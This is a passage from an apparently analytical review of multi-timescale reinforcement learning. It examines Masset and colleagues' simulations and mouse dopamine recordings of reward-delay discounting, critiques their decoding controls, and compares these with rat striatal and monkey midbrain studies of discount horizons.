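Masset and colleagues report accuracies for all four tasks only for a variant in which the values aren't fully separate. They thought neighbouring brain circuits plausibly share some activity, so they replaced the next value in each TD target with λ times the average over all discount factors plus (1 − λ) times the learner's own estimate. With λ = 0.1 and three discount factors, the accuracies were as follows.

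| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1. Reward time, varying size | 82 ± 5% |
| 2. Hyperbolic value | 94 ± 2% |
| 3. Reward time, unfinished learning | 92 ± 3% |
| 4. Value from one noisy run | 93 ± 3% |

A little sharing therefore does limited harm, but complete sharing destroys the timing information. With λ = 1, each learner's target before the reward is γ times the same average, so its learned value at the cue is γ times a number common to all the learners. The values are then proportional to γ whether the reward is 5 steps away or 30, and the two-discount formula always gives a delay of one step. In a separate simulation that used a regularised inverse instead of the trained network, Masset and colleagues could decode rewards at 5, 10, 15 and 30 steps with λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, but not with λ = 1. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents had a similar problem when they shared one table.

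### The myopic learning bias

Masset and colleagues generalise the fourth task into what they call the myopic learning bias. After limited experience, values learned at a low discount factor are more accurate if the near future is more certain than the far future, and values learned at a high discount factor are more accurate if the far future is more certain. The uncertainty may come from random rewards or from unexplored paths. For example, two routes might each begin predictably and end in a fork where the agent has tried only one branch. Values at a low discount factor then compare the routes better because they give little weight to the ends. If the forks come first and the later outcomes are certain, values at a high discount factor compare them better.

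A second branching maze tests this with two decision points. Most states give a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, and two give a guaranteed reward of 1. Going up is correct at both decision points, but the guaranteed reward is far from the first and close to the second. The agent learns from only three runs. At the first point, an agent with a low discount factor chooses almost at random, since γ = 0.6 discounts a reward of 1 five steps away to only 0.08. At the second, that agent does well, but the random rewards further on mislead an agent with a high discount factor.

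A network trained to use the agent's Q-values to choose the branch was right 77 ± 2% of the time with γ = 0.6 alone, 83 ± 1% with γ = 0.99 alone, and 94 ± 1% with both.

In a grid world, the agent moves at random and finds a few large rewards and penalties. Masset and colleagues measured how often the values it learned from two short runs ranked a pair of states in the same order as the true values at γ = 0.99. They compared rankings because an agent choosing where to go only needs to know which place is better. Low discount factors ranked the states more accurately when the runs started near the rewards, and high ones did when the runs started far away. Values learned at γ = 0.6 could therefore match the true ranking at γ = 0.99 better than values learned at γ = 0.99. This advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew.

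Masset and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Each network chose its actions at γ = 0.99 and also learned Q-values at 25 extra discount factors between 0.6 and 0.99. After training, they measured the rewards that actually followed 25,000 states. Q-values with low discount factors ranked the states more accurately near the landing site, while those with high discount factors were more accurate far from it. The result is averaged over ten networks, and some of the extra Q-values may not describe the policy that controlled the spacecraft.

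An agent can exploit the bias only if it has both kinds of estimate and knows which part of the future is uncertain. In the fourth task, the agent can learn this from the values. Masset and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible, and that an agent might need a separate measure of uncertainty, such as a count of the paths it hasn't explored.

### What a trained decoder can establish

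The evidence that timing information is present is fairly strong because of the control with identical discounts. With the same number of inputs and the same training, the network does worse when all the values share one discount factor, so its capacity alone can't explain its success with different discount factors.

The evidence that reward timing can be recovered is narrow. Each decoder learned from thousands of episodes of one kind of task, and the first only had to choose among 15 possible times for a single reward. It would still report one time if the track contained two rewards, and Masset and colleagues trained a different decoder for that case. They say the fixed linear inversion performs poorly in these tasks because it is so sensitive to noise. To read reward times from an agent's values, an outsider would therefore need either less noisy values or many training examples with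 known reward times.

On the track, the agent doesn't use the decoded time. It has no actions to choose, and removing the decoder wouldn't change its path or its values. Masset and colleagues say that the values in their model serve as a richer description of the state, from which a second network can decode behaviour, and don't produce behaviour directly.

The maze with two decision points comes closer to testing whether the agent uses reward timing, because the network's output there is the agent's move. Masset and colleagues attribute the network's success to judging how far away the certain reward is. But the network goes straight from Q-values to a move without outputting a time, and a fixed weighted sum of the Q-values at γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 might also beat either one alone without estimating time. One could distinguish these explanations by altering the Q-values so that they imply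 a later reward while the weighted sum stays the same, and checking whether the choice changes.

The trained Lunar Lander agent would land the same way without the extra Q-values because, like most of the Atari agent's heads, they don't affect which actions it takes.

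## Decoding reward delay from dopamine neurons in mice

Masset and colleagues first showed in simulation what an agent could gain from values at several discount factors, then looked for such values in recordings from mice. If each dopamine neuron computes its prediction error with its own discount factor, the neurons' responses to a cue that predicts reward should give the cue's value at different discount factors. Regularised inversion should then recover the reward's delay from those responses.

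### Four odours and four delays

Each mouse stood on a wheel with its head fixed, facing three screens. The screens flashed green, and 1.25 seconds later the mouse smelled one of four odours. Each odour predicted water after a different delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The pairing of odours with delays varied at random from mouse to mouse. The green flash signalled that an odour was coming, so the response to the odour would mostly reflect the delay it predicted and not surprise at its arrival. The mice started licking later when the odour predicted a longer wait, so they had learned the delays.

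Eight mice did the task in 36 sessions of about 81 trials, roughly 20 for each odour. The dopamine neurons of these mice respond to light, so the researchers identified a neuron as dopaminergic if it fired promptly after a flash from an optical fibre. They identified 78 in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, and analysed 50. They excluded neurons that fired fewer than two spikes per second after the odours, four neurons that lay too far to the side, and neurons whose responses the fitted curve couldn't predict on trials kept out of the fit.

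No session yielded more than four neurons. The decoded "population" therefore combines neurons from different mice and days, each represented by its average over many trials. Nobody has yet decoded a delay from neurons recorded simultaneously on a single trial.

### A discount factor for each neuron

When the odour arrives there is no water yet, so the reward term in the prediction error is zero. The value just before the odour, which the error subtracts, is the same on every trial because the mouse doesn't know which odour is coming. The response therefore differs between odours only through the discounted value of what each one predicts, which is proportional to γ^τ for a single reward τ seconds away. Masset and colleagues fitted each neuron's firing rate between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds after the odour with

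firing rate = b + aγ^τ

where b is the neuron's baseline, a is its gain, and γ is its discount factor per second of delay. Each neuron supplies four average responses and the curve has three adjustable numbers, so only one response is left over to check the shape.

The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In continuous time the effective horizon is −1/ln γ, which is 1.7 seconds at the average discount factor, about 1 second at one standard deviation below it and 3.8 seconds at one above. The table shows the curve's predicted response to each odour as a fraction of the neuron's gain. The paper's two example neurons have discount factors of 0.34 and 0.72.

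| Discount factor per second | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The odour for the longest delay hardly changes the average neuron's firing from baseline, so most of the information about that delay has to come from the few neurons with high discount factors.

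To check that the spread in discount factors wasn't noise, Masset and colleagues repeatedly split each neuron's trials in half at random and fitted a discount factor to each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.93 on average across neurons, so the neurons do differ in how steeply their responses fall with delay.

### From responses to a decoded delay

To build the decoder, Masset and colleagues used the discount factors fitted to one half of the trials to fill a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each tenth of a second up to 12 seconds. They then inverted this matrix with regularisation. From the other half of the trials, they calculated each neuron's average response to each odour, subtracted the neuron's baseline, and scaled its largest response to 1.

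Multiplying these responses by the inverted matrix gives an expected reward at each future time. Masset and colleagues set negative amounts to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which gives a probability distribution over reward times. They repeated the procedure 200 times with different splits, and the average distributions closely matched the true delays.

The rescaling assumes that one reward will certainly arrive within 12 seconds, so the decoder would output a time even for an odour that predicted no water. Only the delay varies between the odours, so the experiment also doesn't test whether the neurons can separate a reward's size from its timing. When the size is fixed and a neuron's gain is known, one discounted value is enough to determine the delay. The maze simulation was a harder test because its rewards came in ten sizes.

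### The controls

Masset and colleagues measured accuracy with the 1-Wasserstein distance. When there is one true delay, this is the average gap between that delay and the decoded times, weighted by the probability of each time. They compared the decoder with three alternatives.

The shuffled version gives each neuron the decoding weights of another neuron chosen at random. The single-discount version keeps each neuron's own baseline and gain but replaces its discount factor with the population average. Each neuron's response then gives one estimate of the delay, and these estimates form the distribution. The last alternative replaces the exponential curves in the matrix with hyperbolic ones. The table gives p-values from one-tailed tests of whether the original decoder was more accurate.

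| Compared with | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled neurons | 0.00012 | < 10^−20 | < 10^−20 | < 10^−20 |
| Single discount factor | 1 | < 10^−31 | 0.0135 | < 10^−14 |
| Hyperbolic curves | 1 | < 10^−31 | < 10^−33 | < 10^−3 |

A p-value of 1 in a one-tailed test means the difference went in the opposite direction from the one tested, so the single-discount version was more accurate at 0.6 seconds.

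Using the wrong discount factor multiplies each neuron's decoded delay by a constant, so the error is small when the delay is short. For example, if the single-discount version reads the two example neurons with the average discount factor of 0.56, the neuron with γ = 0.72 gives a delay of 2.1 seconds for the 3.75-second odour and 0.3 seconds for the 0.6-second odour. The neuron with γ = 0.34 gives 7.0 and 1.1 seconds. Regularised inversion spreads even a near reward over a range of times, and at 0.6 seconds this spread probably adds more error than the wrong discount factors do.

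The advantage over shuffled neurons is also weakest at 0.6 seconds, the shortest delay. If the decoder scales each neuron by its largest response across the four odours, as the paper's chart of the responses does, nearly every neuron has a response close to 1 at that delay, so shuffling them changes little.

The very small p-values call for some caution, because the tests treat the 200 random splits as independent observations although all of them reuse the same 50 neurons. The p-values show that the result is stable when the trials are divided differently, but not how it would vary with new neurons or new mice. Decoding also worked separately in the two mice with enough neurons, though slightly less accurately.

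Masset and colleagues also decoded simulated neurons with the same fitted parameters and number of trials. Accuracy was about the same as with the real neurons, so they conclude that the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the small amount of data. However, the simulated responses went through the same regularised inversion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of limited data from the blur that the inversion introduces.

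### How circular the test is

Decoding the held-out trials is a weaker test than it sounds, because the fit uses the true delays of all four odours. If a neuron's responses follow its fitted curve, its held-out response to the 3.75-second odour will be close to γ^3.75, which is its entry in the matrix column for 3.75 seconds. A decoder built from that matrix should then return about 3.75 seconds. Holding out half the trials stops the decoder from exploiting noise, but the odours and delays are the same in both halves.

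The successful decoding shows that the responses are stable, that they fit the curves reasonably well and that the neurons differ enough for the matrix to be inverted usefully. Any of these could have turned out to be false. It doesn't show that the neurons' activity gives the right time for a delay that wasn't used in the fit.

A stricter test would fit each neuron on three odours and decode the fourth. Three responses are just enough to determine the three adjustable numbers, so the estimates would be noisy, and a new experiment with more delays would be better. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) released the existing recordings and analysis code in *Data and code for 'Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain'*, so anyone can try the test. Masset and colleagues got around the problem by estimating the discount factors in a different task.

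### Ramps on a virtual track

In this task, a mouse saw a corridor that moved past at constant speed, and water arrived 7.35 seconds after the movement began. The mouse could run on its wheel, but running didn't affect the scene. The researchers analysed 90 dopamine neurons from 13 mice, including the eight mice from the odour task.

On average, the neurons' activity rose during the last few seconds before the water, a pattern called a dopamine ramp. But individually, activity rose significantly in 53 neurons, fell significantly in 32, and showed no clear trend in the other five. In some neurons, it fell and then rose.

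Ramps are a puzzle for temporal-difference learning, because a fully trained agent should have no prediction errors on the way to a reward that it predicts perfectly. Masset and colleagues' explanation starts from a single value function that all the neurons share. In continuous time and before any reward arrives, a neuron's prediction error is

δ = dV/dt + ln γ × V

The first term is the growth of value as the reward gets nearer. The second represents the neuron's discounting and is negative because ln γ is below zero. The error is zero only if value grows at the rate at which the neuron discounts.

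Suppose the shared value grows by 58% of its current size per second, the rate at which a neuron with γ = 0.56 has zero error. As the value rises from 0.25 to 1, which takes about 2.4 seconds, the error of a neuron with γ = 0.72 rises from 0.06 to 0.25, and the error of a neuron with γ = 0.34 falls from −0.12 to −0.50. Far-sighted neurons therefore ramp up and short-sighted neurons ramp down, although both receive the same value.

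If the value function isn't exponential, no neuron's discount factor matches it throughout, and the errors of neurons with intermediate discount factors can change direction. For example, if the value is 1/(1+t) at t seconds before the reward, the error of a neuron with γ = 0.5 falls until 1.9 seconds before the reward and then rises.

To fit the recordings, Masset and colleagues let the shared value function take any shape and gave each neuron its own gain, baseline and discount factor. The best-fitting function curved upwards towards the reward, and the discount factors averaged 0.42 per second with a standard deviation of 0.23. The model reproduced the rising, falling and mixed ramps.

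The fitted discount factors correlated at 0.81 with the slopes of the ramps. Masset and colleagues take this as a sign that slope measures discounting well. It also means that the fit largely converts slopes into discount factors, so anything else that tilted a neuron's activity would also affect its fitted discount factor. The odour task provides an independent check.

### The same neurons in both tasks

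Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. The discount factors from the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45 (P = 0.0013). When they correlated randomly chosen pairs of estimates instead of the averages, the mean correlation was 0.34. They conclude that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among the others, is a property of the cell and doesn't depend on the task.

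Neurons whose odour response falls steeply with delay tend to ramp down on the track, as the temporal-difference account predicts. This is informative because one might instead expect a neuron that responds only to nearby rewards to fire more as a reward approaches. However, the rank correlation of 0.45 is only moderate. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank, and the odour-task estimates are too reliable for noise in them to explain most of the rest.

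Masset and colleagues then used the discount factors from the track to decode delays from the odour responses. This was more accurate than decoding with shuffled neurons for the three longer delays (p < 10^−4), but not for the 0.6-second delay.

This result avoids most of the circularity, since the track data contain nothing about the odours or their delays. The decoder still needs the neurons' baselines, which come from the odour task. The paper compares the track-based decoder only with shuffled neurons, not with a single discount factor. The comparison shows that the ordering of neurons carries over between tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the decoded delays are correct in seconds. These delays may well be too short. If a neuron with γ = 0.56 in the odour task had γ = 0.42 on the track, the track-based decoder would read a delay of 3.75 seconds as 2.5 seconds.

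### One shared value function or many

Decoding a delay from values requires each discount factor to have its own value, yet the model of the ramps gives all the neurons one value function. Masset and colleagues also describe a model in which each neuron has its own value function and the neurons share only an expectation of when the reward will come. The mouse can see from the moving corridor how far it has to go, so this expectation becomes more precise as the water gets nearer. Each improvement changes the value by an amount that the previous step didn't predict, which produces ramps. The two models fit the recordings about equally well, so the ramps don't show whether the neurons share a value function. The models' discount factors correlate at 0.93.

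If the neurons shared a value completely, their responses in the odour task, after correction for baseline and gain, would all decline in the same way as the reward delay increased from 0.6 to 9.375 seconds. The recorded responses decline at very different rates, so the neurons' values can't be fully shared, at least in that task.

Masset and colleagues reconcile the tasks with partial sharing. In their simulations, 10% sharing left reward times decodable, and it also makes the prediction errors ramp up or down according to the discount factor. They say this model accounts for both tasks qualitatively, but they did not fit it to the recordings, so the actual degree of sharing is unknown.

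### Exponential or hyperbolic neurons

The decoding assumes that each neuron discounts exponentially, but earlier work in monkeys had suggested otherwise. In *Influence of Reward Delays on Responses of Dopamine Neurons*, Kobayashi and Schultz (2008) tested whether delaying a reward reduces dopamine neurons' response to the cue that predicts it, even when the animal has no choice to make. The response to the cue fell with delay along a hyperbolic curve, similar to the one that described the monkeys' choices. The response to the reward itself grew with delay, which they thought might reflect uncertainty about its timing and incomplete learning.

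Masset and colleagues compared the two curves on their 50 neurons and found that the exponential fitted better overall (P = 2.2 × 10^−5). They attribute the disagreement with the monkey study to how that study measured the response at zero delay. It used the response to an uncued reward, and unexpected rewards evoke large responses that may include a reaction to the surprising event itself.

Such a bias would make an exponential neuron look hyperbolic. A neuron with γ = 0.9 per second should respond at 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19 of its full strength for delays of 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. If the measurement at zero delay gives 1.5 instead of 1, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, as a hyperbola does. This explanation is plausible, but Masset and colleagues did not reanalyse the monkey data to confirm it.

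Their own comparison of exponential and hyperbolic curves has weaknesses too. The adjustable baseline lets an exponential imitate a hyperbola. For example, an exponential with γ = 0.6, a gain of 0.71 and a baseline of 0.09 matches 1/(1+τ) to within 0.03 at all four delays. The selection of neurons may also have favoured the exponential because, before comparing the two curves, the researchers seem to have excluded neurons that the exponential predicted badly. They say that the poorly fitted neurons were often unusual ones that also lacked a strong response to reward.

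It is also hard to tell from choices whether an animal discounts hyperbolically or exponentially. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, monkeys valued rewards delayed by 4, 8 and 16 seconds at about 25%, 50% and 75% less than a reward after 2 seconds, and a hyperbola fitted this decline. A hyperbola with k = 0.25 gives losses of 25%, 50% and 70%. An exponential with a rate of 0.11 per second gives 20%, 48% and 79%, which isn't much worse. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, three monkeys chose between a small immediate reward and larger delayed ones. Both curves fitted their choices closely, and the exponential fitted better in 85% of cases.

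Even if single neurons discount exponentially, combining them could still produce hyperbolic behaviour, as in the model of Kurth-Nelson and Redish. Naoshige Uchida, a senior researcher on the mouse study, says in *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, a news article from his department, Harvard MCB, that the results "seem to support such an idea". This support is indirect because the mice never chose between rewards, so the study did not measure preferences that could be compared with the combined curve.

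### Licking and the use of the timing

Licking is the closest thing to a behavioural measure. Masset and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the rate at which mice licked in the first 0.6 seconds after each odour, which gave a behavioural discount factor for each neuron's recording session. This factor didn't correlate significantly with the neuron's own discount factor in either of the two mice with enough neurons (r = −0.29, P = 0.27, and r = −0.03, P = 0.9). On the virtual track, they compared the neurons' discount factors with the increase in licking as the water approached. The correlations in these two mice ranged from −0.11 to 0.17, and none was significant.

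If neurons fired more when a mouse licked eagerly, the fitted discount factors might have reflected movement. A further check compared trials with much licking and trials with little. The fitted discount factors didn't change in one mouse and rose by 0.09 in the other, which is small next to the standard deviation of 0.19 among that mouse's neurons, so licking seems to have had little effect on the measurement.

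The result doesn't show whether mice use the timing. The missing correlation isn't evidence against use, because an animal combines thousands of neurons and its behaviour needn't match one neuron's discount factor. But nothing in the experiments ties a mouse's behaviour to the spread of discount factors. The mice clearly knew the delays, since they timed their licking by them, but they could have learned them through some other system. Paul Masset says something similar in the Harvard MCB article: the work shows that the brain has the machinery for learning at multiple timescales, and the next step is to understand how it uses that machinery in real decisions.

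The article also describes a companion study from Joseph Paton's laboratory in Lisbon. The two groups coordinated but ran separate experiments, and Uchida says they reached the same main conclusions and essentially replicated each other.

### If dopamine doesn't follow temporal-difference learning

Inferring a neuron's discount factor assumes that the neuron signals a temporal-difference error. Several lines of work argue against this assumption, and they cast doubt on the mouse results to different degrees.

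*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that in mice the learning rate is proportional to the time between rewards, so total learning over a fixed period is the same whether there are many pairings of cue and reward or few. In standard models, more pairings produce more learning. The study explains its result with a model in which the animal learns retrospectively. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come, and that dopamine responses to cues reflect this.

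If the animal learns timing directly, a cue's response could fall with delay without any discounting. One simple measure of a cue's information is the logarithm of the ratio between the usual time between rewards and the cue's delay. Trials in the odour task started 17 to 20 seconds apart, so this measure is about 3.4, 2.5, 1.6 and 0.7 for the four odours. That steady decline could account for the average neuron's response. It doesn't explain why some neurons' responses decline much faster than others, or why the same neurons ramp in different directions on the track, unless the theory adds a parameter for each neuron that acts much like a discount factor.

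Temporal-difference models need the brain to represent each moment between a cue and its reward, so that each moment can have a value. Earlier versions assumed that every stimulus comes with a fixed set of these representations, which Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) consider unworkable as the number of stimuli grows. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, they propose a model in which the brain learns its representations of time. This affects how the mouse could learn the value of an odour that predicts water 9.375 seconds later, with nothing happening in between. The fitted curves describe the responses after learning, so they would still hold if the mouse had learned those responses in a different way.

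*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* poses a more direct challenge. In three experiments, the researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons with light during learning. An ordinary prediction error should have made the preceding cues valuable, but the cues didn't gain value, and the rats instead learned which events followed which. If that holds generally, dopamine responses could still differ in their discounting, but they might not train a set of values for the rest of the brain to decode.

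Other objections concern ramps. In *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, monkeys saw cues followed by one of two equally likely amounts of liquid. Activity during the wait was higher when the two amounts differed more, but the response to the liquid was unaffected. This is hard to explain if activity during the wait comes from prediction errors, which should also change the response to the liquid. *Tamping Ramping* derives ramps from a slowly changing signal, (1 − γ) times the next state's value. Value grows as a reward approaches, so this signal can only rise and cannot by itself explain the 32 neurons whose activity fell.

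Ramps could also come from forgetting, as Kato and Morita (2025) propose in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*. If learned values fade a little all the time, a small positive error has to keep restoring them, and this error is largest near the reward, where the value is largest. In this simple form, forgetting also produces only rising ramps. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, link ramps to the timing of events in the animal's surroundings. If so, a neuron's ramp on the track may depend partly on how rewards are spaced in that task, which could be one reason the discount factors from the two tasks agree only moderately.

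New evidence also supports the temporal-difference account. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes monkeys in a task with several steps, where dopamine responses closely followed the difference between the discounted sum of future rewards and its prediction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that the brain's wiring performs this calculation. When the researchers stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine, the responses of dopamine neurons matched γV(now) − V(a moment ago), with γ below 1. During long stimulation, when the input was steady, the responses settled below zero, as (γ − 1)V would, and went lower as the stimulation got stronger.

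The circuit's discount factor is the ratio of the positive to the negative part of its response to a brief input, which suggests a way to measure a dopamine neuron's discount factor without cues, delays or fitted value functions. If these ratios varied across neurons and agreed with the discount factors from the odour task, the decoding would no longer depend on curves fitted to the delays it is meant to recover.

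## Reward time, reward size and brain region in dopamine signals

In the mouse odour task, the odours differed only in the delay before reward, so the recordings couldn't show whether dopamine neurons also represent the size of a future reward. The companion study from Joseph Paton's laboratory in Lisbon examined that question. Other groups have compared horizons across brain regions, which bears on where a set of values learned at many discount factors might be held and whether anything could read all of them.

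### A map of time and size

The Lisbon study started from the finding that dopamine neurons together signal a range of possible reward sizes as well as the average. In an account by the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), Paton calls this a fairly simple way for the brain to judge risk. His colleague Sousa wondered whether the neurons carry more information, with each one sensitive to its own combination of features of the future reward. The study maps two of those features, time and size, together.

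A joint map holds more information than separate lists of likely sizes and delays. Suppose one cue leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 after one second or 4 after six seconds, and another leads with equal probability to 4 after one second or 1 after six. Both cues have the same two lists, but an animal that has to leave after three seconds can expect 0.5 from the first cue and 2 from the second. A plain bank of values also separates these cues, but unlike a joint map, it can't distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average.

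For neurons to supply such a map, their preferences for time and for size have to vary independently. In the Laplace code, for example, decoding requires several discount factors at each reward-size threshold. If only far-sighted neurons responded to large rewards, those neurons would all have about the same discount factor, and their responses couldn't distinguish a likely large reward far off from an unlikely one close by. Finding some neurons that differ in discounting and others that differ in their response to size is therefore not enough.

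The Lisbon neurons also seem to discount future reward much more slowly than the Harvard ones. According to *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the Lisbon neurons had a discount factor of about 0.9 per second (an effective horizon of 9.5 seconds), against 0.56 (1.7 seconds) for the neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded in the odour task. That is a large gap for two studies that, in Uchida's words, essentially replicated each other.

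Part of such a gap could come from the fitting. For a hypothetical neuron with γ = 0.56 and a baseline half its gain, fitting a curve with an adjustable baseline to the calculated responses at the odour task's four delays recovers 0.56. Fitting a curve without a baseline, as a straight line to the logarithms of the same responses, gives 0.91. The diversity of discount factors within each study is therefore a safer finding than the average.

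### Three horizons in the rat striatum

Dopamine neurons send most of their axons to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, compared dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, using 20 rats. The ventral striatum is usually associated with motivation, the dorsomedial striatum with cognition and the dorsolateral striatum with movement. The researchers measured release through optical fibres, using a fluorescent sensor that brightens when dopamine binds to it. In the ventral striatum, the fibres targeted the core of the nucleus accumbens. Each fibre collects light from many axons at once, so the method measures the dopamine a region receives but cannot distinguish single neurons.

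They first recorded spontaneous dopamine fluctuations in 13 rats outside any task, and measured how quickly the signal at one moment stopped predicting the signal a little later. This took the least time in the dorsolateral striatum and the most in the ventral striatum. An unexpected click from the food dispenser, which the rats knew meant a sugar pellet, raised dopamine in all three regions. The rise was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum. During a later task, the dorsolateral rise lasted only about 120 milliseconds at half its height.

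A faster signal doesn't necessarily mean a shorter horizon. The dorsal striatum clears dopamine more quickly, which shortens every rise there regardless of what the neurons compute. Mohebi and colleagues doubt that clearance alone explains such different spontaneous signals, but this measure is the least informative about reward prediction.

The next measure was how far back in time past rewards affected each region's dopamine response. Twelve rats poked their noses into ports for pellets, and the chance of a pellet changed without warning between 10% and 90%. A rat that has recently earned many pellets expects more, so the click should surprise it less and release less dopamine. The researchers kept a running count that rose by one with each pellet and then decayed. They tried decay times from 1 to 2,500 seconds and for each region chose the one at which a higher count best predicted a smaller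 response to the click. The best decay time was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial and longest in the ventral (P = 2 × 10^−5). The rats' behaviour showed similar expectations in all these sessions, so differences in mood or effort between sessions don't explain the ordering.

In temporal-difference learning, how far into the past a value estimate draws on rewards depends on the step size α, and how far into the future it looks depends on the discount factor γ. The theory doesn't require these two horizons to match. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that the brain matches them because predicting the next minute requires samples from several past minutes. This would also explain why the estimated past horizon can be longer than the future one.

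### Discounting in the three regions

Only the last measure concerns discounting. In a preliminary task, each tone signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet about three seconds after the tone began. Dopamine responses in the dorsomedial striatum distinguished the tones well. Dorsolateral responses to all three tones were small, but the 75% tone clearly reduced the later response to the pellet, so the region had learned the prediction. Ventral responses were large but distinguished the tones poorly, and the 0% tone still raised dopamine after 15 days of training.

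Different horizons can explain both oddities. Mohebi and colleagues built a neural network with three groups of units that differed only in their time constant τ, the continuous-time version of the effective horizon. They set τ to 2 seconds for the group representing the dorsolateral striatum, 10 seconds for the dorsomedial and 1,000 seconds for the ventral. These are model settings; the paper plots the values fitted to the rats but doesn't give the numbers. The table shows the true value of each tone at these settings, including rewards from later trials. The calculation assumes that trials start 25.6 seconds apart, the average in this task, and that each brings half a pellet on average.

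| Time constant | 75% tone | 25% tone | 0% tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 s | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 s | 19.97 | 19.47 | 19.22 |

At a 2-second horizon, even the best tone is worth little. At 1,000 seconds, every tone is worth about 20 pellets, nearly all of them from later trials. The absolute difference between the 75% and 0% tones is larger at 1,000 seconds than at 10, but it is under 4% of the total value and takes long to learn because the rewards vary so much. With further training, the model's long-horizon group learned to separate the tones. The model therefore predicts that ventral discrimination is poor because learning is slow, and testing this fully would require training the rats for more than 15 days.

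To measure discounting directly, the researchers trained five new rats on tones that signalled a pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, each with a 75% chance. All three regions responded more to shorter delays. In the ventral striatum the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an unexpected pellet, whereas in the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller. For each session they fitted

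response = b + A e^(−t/τ)

where b is a baseline and A a gain. The time constant was again shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral (P = 5 × 10^−5), and a hyperbolic curve gave the same ordering. So did a fit without the baseline.

The test counts 35 recordings as separate observations, although they come from five rats over three days each. The researchers also treated an unexpected pellet as a delay of zero, which Masset and colleagues blame for making the earlier monkey neurons look hyperbolic. If surprise adds more to the pellet response in one region than in another, it could shift the time constants, but it probably wouldn't produce the same ordering in the nose-poke task, which involved no delays.

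### Depth in the monkey midbrain

Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, looked for a gradient among the neurons that release dopamine. They reanalysed recordings of 51 presumed dopamine neurons from two monkeys that had spent months practising a task with several rewards in a row. The monkey first searched among three buttons for the one that gave juice, usually finding it within three trials, and could then press it for juice on two more trials.

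Here the discount factor applies per trial and affects how a neuron's response to the start of a trial changes through the series. In an illustrative example, the chances of juice are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the search trials and 0.95 on each repeat, and the monkey tries again if its third search fails.

| Discount factor per trial | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
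| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.66 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

With γ = 0, the response follows the chance of juice on the current trial and stays high to the end. With γ = 0.66, it peaks on the third search, when three rewards are close, and falls as they run out. For each neuron, Enomoto and colleagues found the γ whose pattern of values correlated best with its firing. Because a correlation ignores scale and offset, they didn't need to fit a gain or a baseline. The best γ was 0.66 for one neuron deep in the midbrain and 0 for a shallower one.

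The best γ rose by about 0.1 for each millimetre of depth (p = 0.006), so neurons in the ventromedial midbrain discounted future reward less than those in the dorsolateral midbrain. Dorsolateral neurons project mainly to the dorsal striatum and ventromedial ones to the ventral striatum, so the direction of this difference matches the result in rats. The step size α didn't vary with depth.

Depth explained only 15% of the variation in γ, however, and neurons with low and high γ sat side by side. Half of the 24 dorsolateral neurons had discount factors averaging 0.07, and the other half averaged 0.73. Among the 27 ventromedial neurons, 18 averaged 0.43 and 9 averaged 0.96. Many dorsolateral neurons therefore had higher discount factors than most ventromedial ones. Enomoto and colleagues attribute some of this to noise in the single-neuron estimates, which is reasonable with five average responses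 per neuron, but noise alone would probably not split the dorsolateral neurons into two such distinct groups.

### A discount factor from stimulation

All of these estimates depend on what the animal learned about the cues. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* avoids this by supplying the value signal artificially. The researchers made D1 neurons, named after the dopamine receptor they carry, sensitive to light in the nucleus accumbens of mice. When mice learned that an odour predicted reward, these neurons acquired a response to it that resembled a value signal. In mice that had learned no task, the researchers drove the neurons with seven patterns of light pulses, including steady trains, a rising ramp and a falling ramp, and recorded the dopamine that followed.

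They modelled the response as a smoothed and scaled version of the prediction error that Masset and colleagues used for ramps, taking the D1 neurons' activity as the value V. During steady stimulation only the discounting term, ln γ × V, remains, which explains why dopamine settled below its resting level.

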